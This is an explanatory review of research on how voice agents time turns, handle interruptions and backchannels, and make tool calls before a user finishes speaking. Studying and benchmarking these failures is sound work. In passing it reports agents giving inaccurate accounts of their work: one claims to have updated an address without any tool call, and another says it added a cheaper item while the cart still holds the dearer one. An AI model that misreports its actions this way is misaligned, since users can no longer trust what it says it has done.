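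Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed conversations. Logical and transcription errors were the most common, and only five failures came mainly from faulty speech detection or an agent that stopped responding. Many agents could not get a customer's name or email address right even when the customer spelled it out, which blocked everything that followed. One agent said it had updated a shipping address without making a tool call.

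Timing still affected the results. When the researchers added only interruptions, backchannels and similar behavior to the shop tasks, OpenAI's completion rate dropped from 71 to 57 percent and Google's from 45 to 33. xAI's rose from 48 to 52. Real callers might cause more trouble, since the simulated ones had perfect memories and were unusually patient.

The agents in this test date from December 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1, paired with its GPT-6 Astra model, ranked first on Tau3, a newer benchmark of spoken customer service. This is evidence that a conversational model with a strong background model can complete more tasks, but it does not show how well GPT-Live-1 times its turns.

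### When silence is the right answer

Most of these tests assume that an agent should answer promptly when a turn ends and stay quiet until then. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue that the right timing depends on what the speaker is doing. Someone who asks for a train time wants an immediate answer. Someone who says "I don't know, maybe I should just quit" may want a moment to think, and someone telling a story may welcome an "mm-hm" mid-sentence.

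Their benchmark, TACT, contains 9,728 episodes, nearly all from recorded conversations. At least three people labelled each episode with one of six speaker intentions, such as seeking an immediate answer, reflecting, or holding the floor. The researchers then compared each model's timing with human timing for the same intention, so a two-second delay could count as slow in one episode and suitable in another.

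Human listeners replied within a second in 78 percent of episodes where the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but in only 12 percent where the speaker was reflecting and 7 percent where the question was rhetorical. Moshi replied within a second at least 95 percent of the time in all three cases. The best of 11 systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47 out of 1, and people scored 0.86. People's timing changed considerably from one speaker to another, but the models' timing barely changed when the researchers gave them a description of a different speaker's habits.

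The choice of test changed the rankings. Moshi ranked second in Shamsaie and Modarressi's reproduction of the Full-Duplex-Bench scoring but tenth on TACT. Between the same two tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with minimal thinking dropped from first to third, while the version with more thinking rose from seventh to second. Across 88 combinations of system and condition, TACT had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgments of timing, compared with 0.46 for the Full-Duplex-Bench scoring.

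The people who labelled each episode could see how the conversation continued, which an agent cannot. The people in the recordings couldn't either, and they still timed their replies well, but some were on video calls and could see each other, while the models had only sound and written background. TACT is therefore a fair measure of how far the models are from human behavior, though some of the gap may reflect missing information.

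The objection applies to any single score for turn-taking, including TACT's. An agent that never responds would score 0.18 overall on TACT but 0.42 for handling pauses, better than all seven open models in the comparison. Averages on Full-Duplex-Bench can hide the opposite error, speaking when the agent should wait. In the results from Chang and colleagues, Moshi averaged 63 percent across finished turns, interruptions and pauses, even though it spoke at every pause.

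## When the user speaks over the agent

Users often start talking before a voice agent has finished. *SpokenUS* (2026), which describes a program that simulates callers, cites research from 2015 in which users interrupted up to 25 percent of a system's responses. Users interrupt to correct a mistake, to say that they haven't understood, or to move on when they have heard enough.

Suppose a caller is making an insurance claim. The agent has taken down the caller's home address and is listing the documents to send when the caller says, "Actually, it was my work address." This example is adapted from *IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a test of how voice agents recover from interruptions. The agent has to detect the caller's voice, recognise it as a barge-in, stop talking, work out how much of the list the caller heard, and change the address on the claim. If it handles the interruption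 correctly but doesn't change the address, it will still file the claim with the wrong one.

### Detecting the user's voice

On a speakerphone, the microphone picks up the agent's voice as well as the caller's. An agent that mistook this echo for the caller would keep interrupting itself. To prevent this, an echo canceller estimates how the device's output will sound at the microphone and subtracts that estimate from the incoming signal. Some echo can remain, and Jiang and colleagues list it and background noise among the causes of false interruptions.

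A voice activity detector then looks for speech in the remaining audio. An ordinary detector reacts to any voice, including one on television. *FireRedChat* uses a detector that picks out the main speaker, and its developers report far fewer false stops from noise and other voices. Such a detector can't help when the caller coughs, says "mm-hm" or speaks to someone else in the room.

### Speed against selectivity

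A caller who says "yeah" may mean "go on" or may be starting to say "Yeah, but that's the wrong address." The two sound alike at the first syllable, so an agent that stops there will stop for both. If it waits to hear more, it talks over the caller in the meantime.

*TurnBench* measures this trade-off on the same recorded conversations it uses for ends of turns. They contain 1,151 interruptions that took the floor and 17,511 backchannels and noises that a system should ignore. Recall here is the share of these interruptions that a system detected in time, and the false-positive rate is the share of backchannels and noises that it wrongly reported as interruptions.

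| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loudness threshold | 0.996 | 0.445 | 123 ms |
| OpenAI, silence mode | 0.990 | 0.458 | 184 ms |
| OpenAI, semantic mode | 0.484 | 0.271 | 196 ms |
| SmartTurn v3 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 159 ms |
| ESPnet (trained on telephone calls) | 0.573 | 0.080 | 210 ms |
| Kyutai | 0.898 | 0.081 | 559 ms |
| VAP | 0.945 | 0.107 | 994 ms |

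OpenAI's silence mode caught nearly every interruption within a fraction of a second, but it also triggered on 46 percent of the backchannels and noises, about as often as a simple loudness threshold. Fast systems with fewer false alarms missed many of the interruptions. VAP did well on both measures but took almost a second.

Jiang and colleagues rate VAP the strongest system, but Kyutai's may be a better compromise. It missed about five more interruptions per hundred than VAP, but it decided in little more than half the time and raised fewer false alarms. This is surprising because Kyutai's system has no interruption detector. The researchers used its end-of-turn score instead, treating a low probability that the speaker had finished as a sign of an interruption. They did the same with SmartTurn, so its poor recall is weak evidence about detectors designed for interruptions.

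Even a low false-positive rate can produce many needless stops, because the recordings contain about 15 backchannels and noises for every interruption. At the rates in the table, the silence mode would stop wrongly about seven times for each interruption it caught, and VAP 1.7 times. The ratio would differ for a real agent, since these sounds matter only while it is talking and people may say "mm-hm" less often to a machine. Backchannels and noises triggered the silence mode 54 percent of the time in casual talk, where backchannels are most common, and 38 percent of the time in arguments.

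VAP's delay is less of a problem than it looks, because people who lost the floor in these recordings typically kept talking for longer than the delay. A caller who waits one second for an agent to stop is waiting about as long as they would for a person.

Some developers think a classifier can decide much sooner. LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* describes a model that examines the first few hundred milliseconds of the user's speech, including how sharply the sound begins, how long it lasts, and its pitch and rhythm. It needed a median of 216 milliseconds of audio. With half a second of overlapping speech, it caught every real interruption in LiveKit's own test, and 86 percent of the interruptions it reported were real. If these results hold up elsewhere, the opening of an interruption contains more information than the *TurnBench* results suggest.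 But the 86 percent figure depends heavily on how many backchannels and noises the test contained, which LiveKit does not report.

Agents in use can still perform much worse. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recorded lines to three agents that negotiate freight prices. Two were cascaded systems, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit on their default settings. Both stopped at almost every backchannel and often took it as the caller's answer. The LiveKit version was recent enough to include the new classifier, but it is on by default only in LiveKit's own cloud or in development mode. The LiveKit agent ran on a local computer, so the classifier may not have been active. All the recordings came from a single speaker.

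### Four kinds of overlap

A user's speech may also be meant for somebody else. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems in four situations. The researchers played one synthetic clip at a time while the system was talking. The clips included 200 interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks to another person and 100 samples of background speech. The remarks to another person were in the user's voice, but quieter and slightly muffled, as if the user had turned away. The background speech was quieter still and in a different voice.

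GPT-4o then classified the transcript of what the system said next as responding to the new speech, carrying on with the earlier answer, expressing confusion, or something else. A system should respond to an interruption and carry on in the other three situations. The table shows how often each system did the right thing, and how long it took to stop talking after an interruption began.

| System | Answered interruptions | Carried on after backchannels | Carried on after remarks to others | Carried on after background speech | Time to stop |
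| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% | 0.23 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% | 1.42 s |
| Moshi | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% | 1.16 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% | 2.20 s |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 2.25 s |

GPT-4o Realtime handled interruptions best, but it also answered 91 percent of the remarks addressed to other people. Amazon's Nova Sonic ignored nearly everything it should have, but it continued its old answer after 71 percent of the real interruptions, so its high scores on the other measures may just mean that it was hard to interrupt.

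But sensitivity doesn't explain every result. Gemini ignored 99 percent of the remarks to others but responded to 70 percent of the background speech, which was quieter and in a stranger's voice. GPT-4o Realtime stopped too readily for backchannels, within about a fifth of a second, but resumed its earlier answer 70 percent of the time.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but a later competition showed the same tension between handling interruptions and ignoring other speech. In ASLP Lab's *Full-Duplex Interaction Track Results*, the second-placed team scored 89.7 for handling interruptions and 57.8 for ignoring other speech. The winning team scored only 79.3 for interruptions, and won partly because it scored 72.2 for ignoring other speech.

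### Do people stop when someone interrupts?

Most of these tests treat a quick stop as the right response to an interruption. Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Adapt, or Yield*, checked this against recordings of unscripted conversations. Listeners tried to take the floor 61 times, and the speaker gave it up in only 24 of those cases. In 28, the speaker kept talking but acknowledged or used what the listener had said. In the other nine, the speaker continued as if nothing had happened.

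Given the same interruptions, the full-duplex model PersonaPlex yielded more often than people did (31 times) and adapted less often (20 times). The difference was larger when the listener was trying to help, for instance by supplying a missing word. People adapted in 45 of 66 such cases and PersonaPlex in 23. A language model assigned these labels and agreed with a human reviewer about three-quarters of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. The sample also includes failed interruptions, which makes people look less willing to yield.

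When the user's words could change an action, it is safer for the agent to stop talking by default. The insurance agent could instead say "work address, got it" and move on to the next document, as in the human example. That would be quick and natural if it had really changed the address, but the caller can't see the claim form and would find it harder to check the change while the agent keeps talking.

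### Stopping the audio

When interrupted, the voice agent in *TASTE2* (2026) closes its connection to the speech generator, discards any audio it has not yet played, resets its interruption signal, and opens a new connection for the next reply. Discarding the audio prevents the rest of the old list from playing after the caller's correction. The agent starts this process as soon as it detects a voice, before it has recognised any words, so it reacts quickly but is presumably also prone to the false alarms that *TurnBench* found in quick detectors.

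### Cutting the record to what the user heard

A voice agent usually generates speech faster than it plays it. When the caller interrupts, the agent may have generated a list of six documents but played only two. If its record of the conversation contains all six, it may continue as if the caller had heard the whole list and never mention the other four.

*PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several errors in which the model responds as if the user had already heard everything it has generated. In one, a user listening to a list of tourist attractions hears the second and asks, "How do I get there?" The model has already generated the fourth and gives directions to that one. In a more serious case, a user says "OK" to an appointment at 10am, but the model has already moved on to a proposal for 2pm and books that instead. These errors can occur even when the speech recognition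 and the answer are both accurate.

The remedy is to remove the unplayed part from the record. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* explains that who does this depends on the type of connection. With WebRTC, which the company recommends for browsers, or SIP, which carries internet telephone calls, OpenAI's server tracks how much audio has played and removes the rest automatically. With a WebSocket connection, the developer's program controls playback, so it has to stop the audio, note how many milliseconds have played, and send that number to the server. If the developer leaves out this last step, the agent still stops speaking, but the model's record includes words the caller never heard.

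OpenAI says its model can't align the transcript precisely with the audio, so when the user interrupts, the service shortens the audio but does not supply a matching, shortened transcript. A developer who relies on a written log has to estimate which word was playing at the time.

PACE makes the correction outside the model, so it can work with services that don't offer one. The user's browser continually reports how much of the reply it has played and attaches the current position to each piece of microphone audio. This lets the server look up what had played when the user started speaking. After an interruption, the server holds back the user's new words, cancels the old reply, gives the model a copy of the audio that played, and then releases the new words.

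Wang and colleagues tested this on 108 cases in which the right answer depended on what the user had heard. A system that only cancelled the old reply interpreted the user's reference correctly in 25.0 percent of cases, compared with 96.3 percent for PACE. The researchers designed the cases to be ambiguous, so the lower figure does not measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The comparison system also could not shorten the record, so the result does not show that PACE is better than OpenAI's method. Played audio is also only a rough guide to what the user heard, since they may have been distracted or on a bad line.

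### How the old address survives

Now return to the insurance claim. The times below are invented, but they are realistic for a fast detector.

| Time after the caller starts speaking | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0.0 s | The caller begins, "Actually, it was my work address" |
| 0.2 s | The system detects a barge-in |
| 0.3 s | The agent stops after "photos of the damage" |
| 0.4 s | The system removes the four unplayed documents from the record |
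| 1.8 s | The caller finishes |
| 2.6 s | The agent says, "Thanks for telling me. You'll also need a repair estimate." |
| One minute later | The agent files the claim with the home address |

This agent would get a perfect score on a timing test. It stopped within a third of a second, waited for the caller to finish, and resumed the list at the right place. Truncating the record also worked, but it could not remove the home address, because the caller had given it several turns earlier.

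The record now contains both addresses. To use the right one, the model has to work out that "it" refers to the earlier address and that the new address replaces it. If the system keeps the claim form separately from the conversation, the model also has to update the form. The user said only "work address," so the agent may need to look up the street and number or ask for them. If the model misses any of these steps, the old address stays on the claim. If the agent has already begun to file the claim, stopping its speech won't stop the filing.

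*DuplexLedger* (2026) tests whether speech models handle such details correctly. A value that the user corrects during an interruption should replace the earlier one, and a backchannel such as "okay" should add nothing to the stored facts. The model also must not save a provisional value just because the user pauses for a long time.

### EchoChain and answers that ignore the correction

*EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answer after an interruption uses the new information. One language model planned each conversation, either a support call, interview coaching or a planning task. A second model wrote the user's lines and an interruption that changed the task, and a synthetic voice spoke them. The interruption always came a fixed time after the tested model started talking. Human reviewers wrote a checklist for each case, and a model passed only if its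 answer met every item.

The reviewers sorted most failures into three types:

- In contextual inertia, the model keeps to its old answer, often after acknowledging the change. One user ruled out caffeine, and the model accepted this but still recommended a drink that contained it.
- In interruption amnesia, the model drops a requirement that it had been following. One model was giving times in two time zones and stopped doing so after a second interruption.
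- In objective displacement, the model answers only the interruption and never finishes the original request.

| Model | Passed | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 |
| GPT-realtime | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 |

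Each of the four models was tested on the same 200 interrupted conversations, and none passed half of them. Interruption amnesia was the most common failure, with 202 cases in total, followed by contextual inertia with 182. An agent that thanks the caller and files the claim with the home address shows contextual inertia.

The benchmark consists of difficult cases, so these pass rates do not represent everyday performance. A conversation was eligible only after an automatic classifier had flagged one of the models as failing it. When the researchers gave the models the same information without interrupting them, in a sample of 48 conversations, failures fell by 40 percent, from 92 to 55. This suggests that most of the failures would have happened without the interruptions. The models are also older than GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live, and they had no bookings or payments to carry out.

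Still, because of contextual inertia, a spoken acknowledgement is poor evidence that the agent has made a change. The agent could read the address back to the caller before filing the claim, but the software should take that address directly from the stored form. If the model wrote the sentence from the conversation, it might say "your work address" while the form still contained the home address.

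### IHBench and resuming the task

An agent that uses the correction may still lose its place in the task. *IHBench* contains 45 synthetic conversations in ten areas of business, including healthcare, travel and financial services. In each, the agent must follow a fixed series of steps, and the user interrupts it mid-sentence at chosen points. There are 428 interruptions in total. The tested model receives the conversation cut off at the interruption and writes the next reply. The test therefore assumes that the agent stopped on time and that its record is accurate, so any failure comes from what it says next.

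Tang and colleagues tested 27 configurations of voice models. An automated judge decided whether each reply advanced the task better than one from GPT-4o Audio, and separately whether it met the two to four criteria for a good recovery. GPT Realtime 2 won the most task comparisons, at 73 percent, but met all the recovery criteria only 62 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning had the best recovery score, at 70 percent. The judge agreed with human raters on recovery about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

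The table shows the lowest and highest recovery scores for each type of interruption among the 17 configurations available only as commercial services.

| What the user does | Cases | What the agent should do | Recovery scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a detail or asks a question | 81 | Deal with it, then resume | 74–83% |
| Raises a different topic | 73 | Answer, then return to the task | 65–90% |
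| Objects to a request | 105 | Reassure and offer alternatives | 64–75% |
| Corrects something they said earlier | 25 | Use the new value and continue | 52–76% |
| Asks to hurry up | 84 | Skip the explanation and move on | 48–69% |
| Says "mm-hm" | 60 | Continue the sentence exactly | 7–68% |

The work address case is a correction, and even the best models failed on about a quarter of corrections. There were only 25 such cases, so the ranking of models on them means little. An agent can also fail after accepting a correction. In one example, a caller removed a hyphen from an email address, and the agent accepted the change but didn't send the summary it had been about to send.

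Six Gemini configurations scored almost the same with a perfect transcript as with audio, so their errors came mostly from how they used the words rather than from mishearing them. Nine configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored about 6 percentage points higher on recovery with text. Most models also got worse at advancing the task as conversations grew longer, which matters for a caller who corrects an address late in a long call.

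Models had the most trouble with backchannels, although they only had to continue their sentence. OpenAI's models did this correctly 7 to 31 percent of the time. Otherwise, they tended to start the sentence again, say something new, or respond to the sound itself, as in "Glad you're following along!" The Gemini 2.5 models continued correctly 62 to 68 percent of the time, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so only 13 to 32 percent of the time.

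A false alarm, in which the agent mistakes a backchannel for an interruption, can do more harm than the short silence it causes. If an agent stops reading out a list of documents when the caller says "mm-hm", it may start again from the beginning or skip to another step, and the caller may never hear what else to send. The surest way to avoid this is to keep talking through the backchannel, which is a reason to accept a slower detector when the agent is reading out something the user needs to hear in full.

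## Acting before the instruction is complete

A voice agent can act in three ways before the user finishes an instruction. It can prepare, by drafting a reply or looking something up. It can speak. Or it can commit, by carrying out a state-changing action based on the part of the instruction it has heard. All three save time if the user adds nothing important. If the user does, preparing wastes some computing power and speaking annoys the user, but committing may spend the user's money.

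### Preparing, speaking and committing

An agent can prepare early without the user noticing. *Voice-Light* describes an agent that starts drafting its reply within about 160 milliseconds of apparent silence. It holds back the text and audio until the speech recogniser has produced a final transcript. It uses the draft if only punctuation or capital letters have changed by then, and discards it if a word has changed. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution*, describe a system that predicts from a partial transcript which tools the user will need, runs them and stores the results. Before a result reaches the language model, a set of rules checks that the user hasn't corrected the details it was based on.

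An agent can also speak early without acting early. NVIDIA's full-duplex model often spoke when the user paused, but Hu and colleagues trained it to say a short phrase, such as "Let me pull that up", before delegating a request that needs a tool. The phrase lasts about a second, which gives the speech recogniser time to finish transcribing the user's last words before the model sends the transcript to the text model that makes the tool calls.

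A voice agent can act too early even if it stays silent until the user finishes speaking. *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works on a request while the user is speaking but replies only after the user stops. In one test, a user wanted a coffee maker for at most $50. The system put a $99.99 model in the shopping cart before the user had finished stating the budget, then searched again and found one for $40. It replied that it had added the cheaper model, but gave a cart total of $99.99. The second search had not removed the first coffee maker.

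A system always does some preparation before it commits, because it has to work out the tool call, but it doesn't need a separate stage whose results it could still discard. Whether an early call counts as preparation or commitment depends on the tool. For example, if the coffee-maker system had only searched for the $99.99 model, the user would never have known.

### Two routes to a wrong action

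An agent can act on half an instruction because its endpointer closed the turn too soon. This happens with the flight request if the timer is set to half a second. OpenAI's service has that setting, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also closed turns after 500 milliseconds of silence in *People Making Conversation* (2026), an evaluation of speech models. Once the turn is closed, the agent will book New York even if every other component works perfectly. The words "actually, make that Boston" then arrive as a new utterance, and the agent has to recognise them as a correction to something it has already begun.

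The other route doesn't involve the endpointer. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model reads the latest partial transcript every half a second and can request a tool each time. Up to two copies of the model can run at once, so one can finish writing a call while the other reads newer words. The system treats the user's turn as unfinished, but each call can only reflect the words available when the copy that wrote it started.

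A user asked for running shoes, remembered that they already had some, and asked for hiking boots instead. The system searched for running shoes, then for hiking boots once the user asked for them, and sent both searches before the user stopped talking. The first search did no harm, but if the tool had placed an order instead, the user would have bought the running shoes.

The two routes need different remedies. A more patient endpointer would help with the flight request, but it would not have helped with the coffee maker, because the system had not classified the user's turn as finished. Xu and colleagues distinguish between producing a call, dispatching it, and establishing what happened afterward. A system can safely produce a call for a $99.99 coffee maker while the user is still speaking, as long as nothing dispatches it.

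Developers accept the risk because acting early saves a lot of time. On average, the system made its first correct call 4.37 seconds before the user finished and began its final answer 4.39 seconds after. The fastest of three conventional cascaded systems made its first correct call 2.45 seconds after the user finished and answered after 8.08 seconds. In one recording, a user kept talking for nearly eight seconds after giving an order number, and nothing they said in that time affected the lookup.

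The benefit depends on when the user gives the necessary details. When users gave all of them early, the system made a correct call before they finished in 73.3 percent of recordings. When a detail came near the end, it did so in 49.2 percent. In 4 percent of all recordings, the system made a correct call but still based its final answer on wrong or outdated results.

### When a complete sentence is not a complete instruction

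An obvious safeguard is to wait until the user has said a complete sentence. The following instructions would defeat it.

| Before the pause | After the pause | If the agent acts at the pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Cancel my order" | "unless it has shipped" | It tries to cancel an order that may have shipped |
| "Transfer five hundred" | "and fifty" | It sends 50 too little |
| "Delete the photos" | "from Tuesday" | It deletes all of them |

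Each instruction is a complete sentence at the pause, so a classifier that detects complete sentences would let the agent go ahead. Listening for words such as "actually" or "no" wouldn't help either, because these users are adding a condition, the rest of a number, and a limit on what to delete, rather than correcting themselves.

The consequences also differ. If the order hasn't shipped, cancelling it early does no harm. If the agent has transferred 500 instead of 550, it can send the missing 50 separately, but if it treats "five hundred and fifty" as a new instruction, it will send 1,050 in total. The deleted photos may be impossible to recover.

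A better test is whether the agent has all the information the tool requires. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on full-duplex models that use tools, sets out such a rule. A call is justified only if every required detail comes from the user's speech, an earlier tool result, or the session context. If the user has corrected a detail, the last version counts. The agent should ask for any missing required detail and use default values for missing optional ones.

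This rule is sensible for a finished request, but all three instructions could pass it at the pause. The agent may already know which order the user means, and it has an amount to transfer. If the date is optional in the deletion tool, leaving it out probably means deleting everything. The agent also can't know which correction is the last while the user is still talking, and the rule depends on that. *Duopra* avoids the problem in its scoring by measuring how promptly the model acts from the actual end of the request, which a live agent has to estimate.

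Some systems wait to act until the details of the request stop changing. In *RASSG*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested several versions of this approach on synthetic speech with simulated tools. They counted stale executions, in which an action becomes irreversible with details that don't match the user's final request. A stale execution still counts as an error even if the system later makes a correct call.

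One method launched a tool as soon as two successive speech-recognition results gave the same details. It produced a stale execution in 50 percent of recordings in a test set designed around later corrections. Hu and Wang's own method required three matching results at 0.96-second intervals, so the details had to stay the same for about two seconds. It still produced stale executions in 49.92 percent of recordings when its mechanism for cancelling doubtful calls was switched off. Matching results show that the recogniser's output is stable, but the user can still change the instruction afterwards.

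### Full-Duplex-Bench v3

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, which Lin and colleagues released in April 2026, provides the most direct evidence of how often voice agents act too early. It contains 100 recordings by 12 people, some native English speakers and others from Korean and Russian backgrounds. Each person received a detailed scenario and made the request in their own words, usually into a built-in microphone. The recordings include fillers such as "um", pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections. After each request, the researchers added 30 seconds of the speaker's own background noise so that the recording didn't suddenly go quiet.

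The tasks involve travel, finance, housing and online shopping, and some require several tool calls in a row. The tools are simulations that run on a local computer and return fixed results immediately, so any delay comes from the agent or its network connection. To pass, an agent has to call exactly the expected tools and get every detail right.

Lin and colleagues tested five speech models and a cascade of OpenAI's Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser. A pre-emptive tool call is one the agent issues before the user finishes speaking, and an interruption is a reply that starts before that point.

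| System | Pre-emptive calls | Interruptions | Passed, all recordings | Passed, self-corrections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime | 10.8% | 13.5% | 0.600 | 0.588 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 16.9% | 19.2% | 0.540 | 0.353 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 17.9% | 14.1% | 0.490 | 0.471 |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 23.2% | 47.9% | 0.410 | 0.353 |
| Grok | 41.6% | 25.5% | 0.430 | 0.294 |
| Cascade | Not reported | 33.0% | 0.450 | 0.176 |

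Grok made pre-emptive calls most often but interrupted only about half as often as Ultravox. It typically made its first call 0.63 seconds after the user finished and didn't speak for another five seconds. Ultravox spoke after 3.88 seconds on average and made its first call after 6.01 seconds, because it nearly always began with a phrase like "Let me check on that". An agent may therefore act before it says anything, or talk over the user before it has done anything.

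Lin and colleagues describe Grok's behavior as silent pre-processing. Whether it is harmless depends on which tools Grok called early, but the pre-emptive rate counts an early exchange-rate calculation the same as an early ticket purchase. Of the 11 tools the paper lists, five only look something up or do a calculation. Five others would book a ticket, change a travel profile, switch the account that pays a bill, cancel a pending action or exchange an order. The last one changes a search filter.

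The pass rule has a similar weakness. It requires exactly the expected calls, so an agent that searches for flights to Rome and then to Milan would presumably fail, as would an agent that books both flights, even though the extra search would not harm the user.

### Corrections and small numbers

The systems that made more pre-emptive calls generally did worse on self-corrections. GPT-Realtime had the lowest rate of pre-emptive calls and the best score on corrections, and Grok had the highest rate and the worst score of the five speech models. Pre-emptive calls are a plausible cause, but they can't be the only one, because the cascade scored worst of all and Lin and colleagues attribute that to its speech recogniser finalising the words too early.

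The scenario in which the user changes Rome to Milan shows how acting early can go wrong. Gemini Live 3.1 made its call too soon and used Rome. Grok called a fifth of a second earlier than Gemini Live 3.1 and also got the details wrong. Gemini Live 2.5, the older version, made its first call 4.23 seconds after the user finished and got the details right, though the judge failed its spoken answer.

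According to Lin and colleagues, the early processing that led Gemini Live 3.1 to search for Rome also makes it fast on simple requests. Their example only partly supports this. When a user made three clear requests in a row, it completed them 3.92 seconds after the user finished, compared with 9.20 seconds for GPT-Realtime. But it made its first call 2.43 seconds after the user finished, so it was fast here without acting before the user had finished.

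The paper mentions 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but the scores for them seem to come from only 17 recordings, since each score is a multiple of one seventeenth. GPT-Realtime passed 10, Gemini Live 2.5 passed 8, Gemini Live 3.1 passed 6, and the cascade passed 3. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 36 to 78 percent for GPT-Realtime and about 6 to 41 percent for the cascade. The best and worst systems probably differ, but the two-recording gap between the Gemini models isn't enough to show that Google's update made its model worse at corrections.

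The cells for pauses are just as small. GPT-Realtime passed 10 of what appear to be 18 recordings in this category, and Grok and Ultravox passed six each. (The paper calls pauses the weakest category for most systems, but in its own table this is true only of GPT-Realtime.)

### The model that acted without speaking

Gemini Live 3.1 did not speak in 22 of the 100 scenarios. It still called tools in 19 of these, and in three it made every call correctly, but a user would not have known that anything had happened. It was silent in nearly half of the hard scenarios and none of the easy ones. GPT-Realtime was silent in only four scenarios, and it made no tool calls in any of them.

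Lin and colleagues call this the "silent worker" pattern. With real tools, it could easily cause duplicate actions. A user who asks for a ticket and hears nothing will probably ask again, and the agent may then buy a second one. In the other 16 scenarios, the agent made calls but didn't get all of them right, and the user would have heard nothing to suggest a mistake.

### Newer systems on the same test

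Several groups have since run newer models on these recordings. The technical report *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) compares the speech model of that name with two competitors. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests two models built on Moshi. The table shows how well each system chose its tools and filled in the details, with GPT-Realtime's original scores for comparison.

| System | Interruptions | Tool choice | Details | Passed |
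| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime | 13.5% | 0.876 | 0.680 | 0.60 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 10.0% | 0.961 | 0.660 | 0.56 |
| SeedDuplex 1.2.6.1 | 4.2% | 0.976 | 0.726 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | 11.1% | 0.937 | 0.626 | 0.54 |
| Context Spanning | 73.7% | 0.855 | 0.567 | 0.47 |
| MoshiRAG | 58.5% | 0.738 | 0.440 | 0.28 |

Better timing in speech doesn't ensure better actions. SeedDuplex interrupted less than a third as often as the original GPT-Realtime but passed the same share of scenarios. The model from Go and colleagues interrupted more than MoshiRAG but completed far more tasks.

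The newest commercial models nearly always pick the right tool, and most of their remaining errors are in the values they pass to it. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) also reports that its open full-duplex model is much better at choosing tools than at filling in these values. In one case from *Duopra*, a model turned the letter O in an order number into a zero. Such an error has nothing to do with timing, so these pass rates are weak evidence of how often the agents acted too soon. The comparison in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* includes neither pre-emptive calls nor a separate score for self-corrections.

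Two of the highest scores come from systems that waited for the whole request. A cascade that Zhang and colleagues tested passed 75 percent of the scenarios, compared with 65 percent for their own system, which used the same model for its final answers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Hu and colleagues tested as a turn-based model, also passed 65 percent. These results come from different judges and set-ups, so they don't prove that waiting is better. Zhang and colleagues counted extra or incorrect calls against their own system only if it made them after the user stopped speaking, so a mistaken purchase during the request would not necessarily have lowered its score.

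Hu and Wang compared rules for when an agent should act, using the same recordings. A stale execution occurred in 77 percent of recordings when the agent acted on the first plausible interpretation, 65 percent when it waited for two matching results, and 40 percent when it waited for the end of the request. The errors in that last case came largely from software misinterpreting the complete request.

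Voice agents can also be too reluctant to act. Chen and colleagues tested a full-duplex model that was supposed to pass requests to a separate model with access to the tools. It did so in only 11 percent of sessions and completed 4.7 percent of the tasks. After they trained it to issue requests, it completed 44.7 percent with the same tool-using model. An agent can avoid pre-emptive calls by doing nothing, so a low rate of these calls is good only if the agent also completes its tasks.

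### Incidents in deployed assistants

There appears to be no publicly documented case in which a deployed assistant made a wrong booking, payment or deletion because it misjudged the end of a user's turn. *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) reported the closest case in September, a fault in Google's smart speakers and displays. On some devices, Gemini Live mistook its own voice for the user's and answered itself. In one user's video, a Nest Hub talked to itself. The user said this went on for about a minute before Gemini crashed. Another user described Gemini setting a timer, hearing its own spoken confirmation and setting the same timer again.

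Google acknowledged that Gemini Live was interrupting itself on some devices and said it had begun to roll out improvements, but it did not explain the cause. The duplicate timer is one person's account on Reddit, and it involves echo, not an unfinished instruction. Still, it shows a deployed assistant taking an unwanted action because it was wrong about who was speaking. The same mistake would cause harm if the assistant placed a second order instead of setting a harmless second timer.

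The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that these errors are rare. An early cut-off can leave what looks like a complete request in the agent's log, so the company has no obvious reason to suspect the endpointer. To trace the error, an investigator would need the audio from after the agent closed the turn and the exact time of each tool call. Users may also blame the mistake on bad speech recognition, which is a more familiar problem.

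### Separate thresholds for speech and action

The simplest voice agents can start both speech and tool calls on the same signal, the endpointer's prediction that the user has finished. This is a problem because a premature tool call can do much more harm than a brief interruption. Booking the wrong flight, for example, could cost hundreds of dollars.

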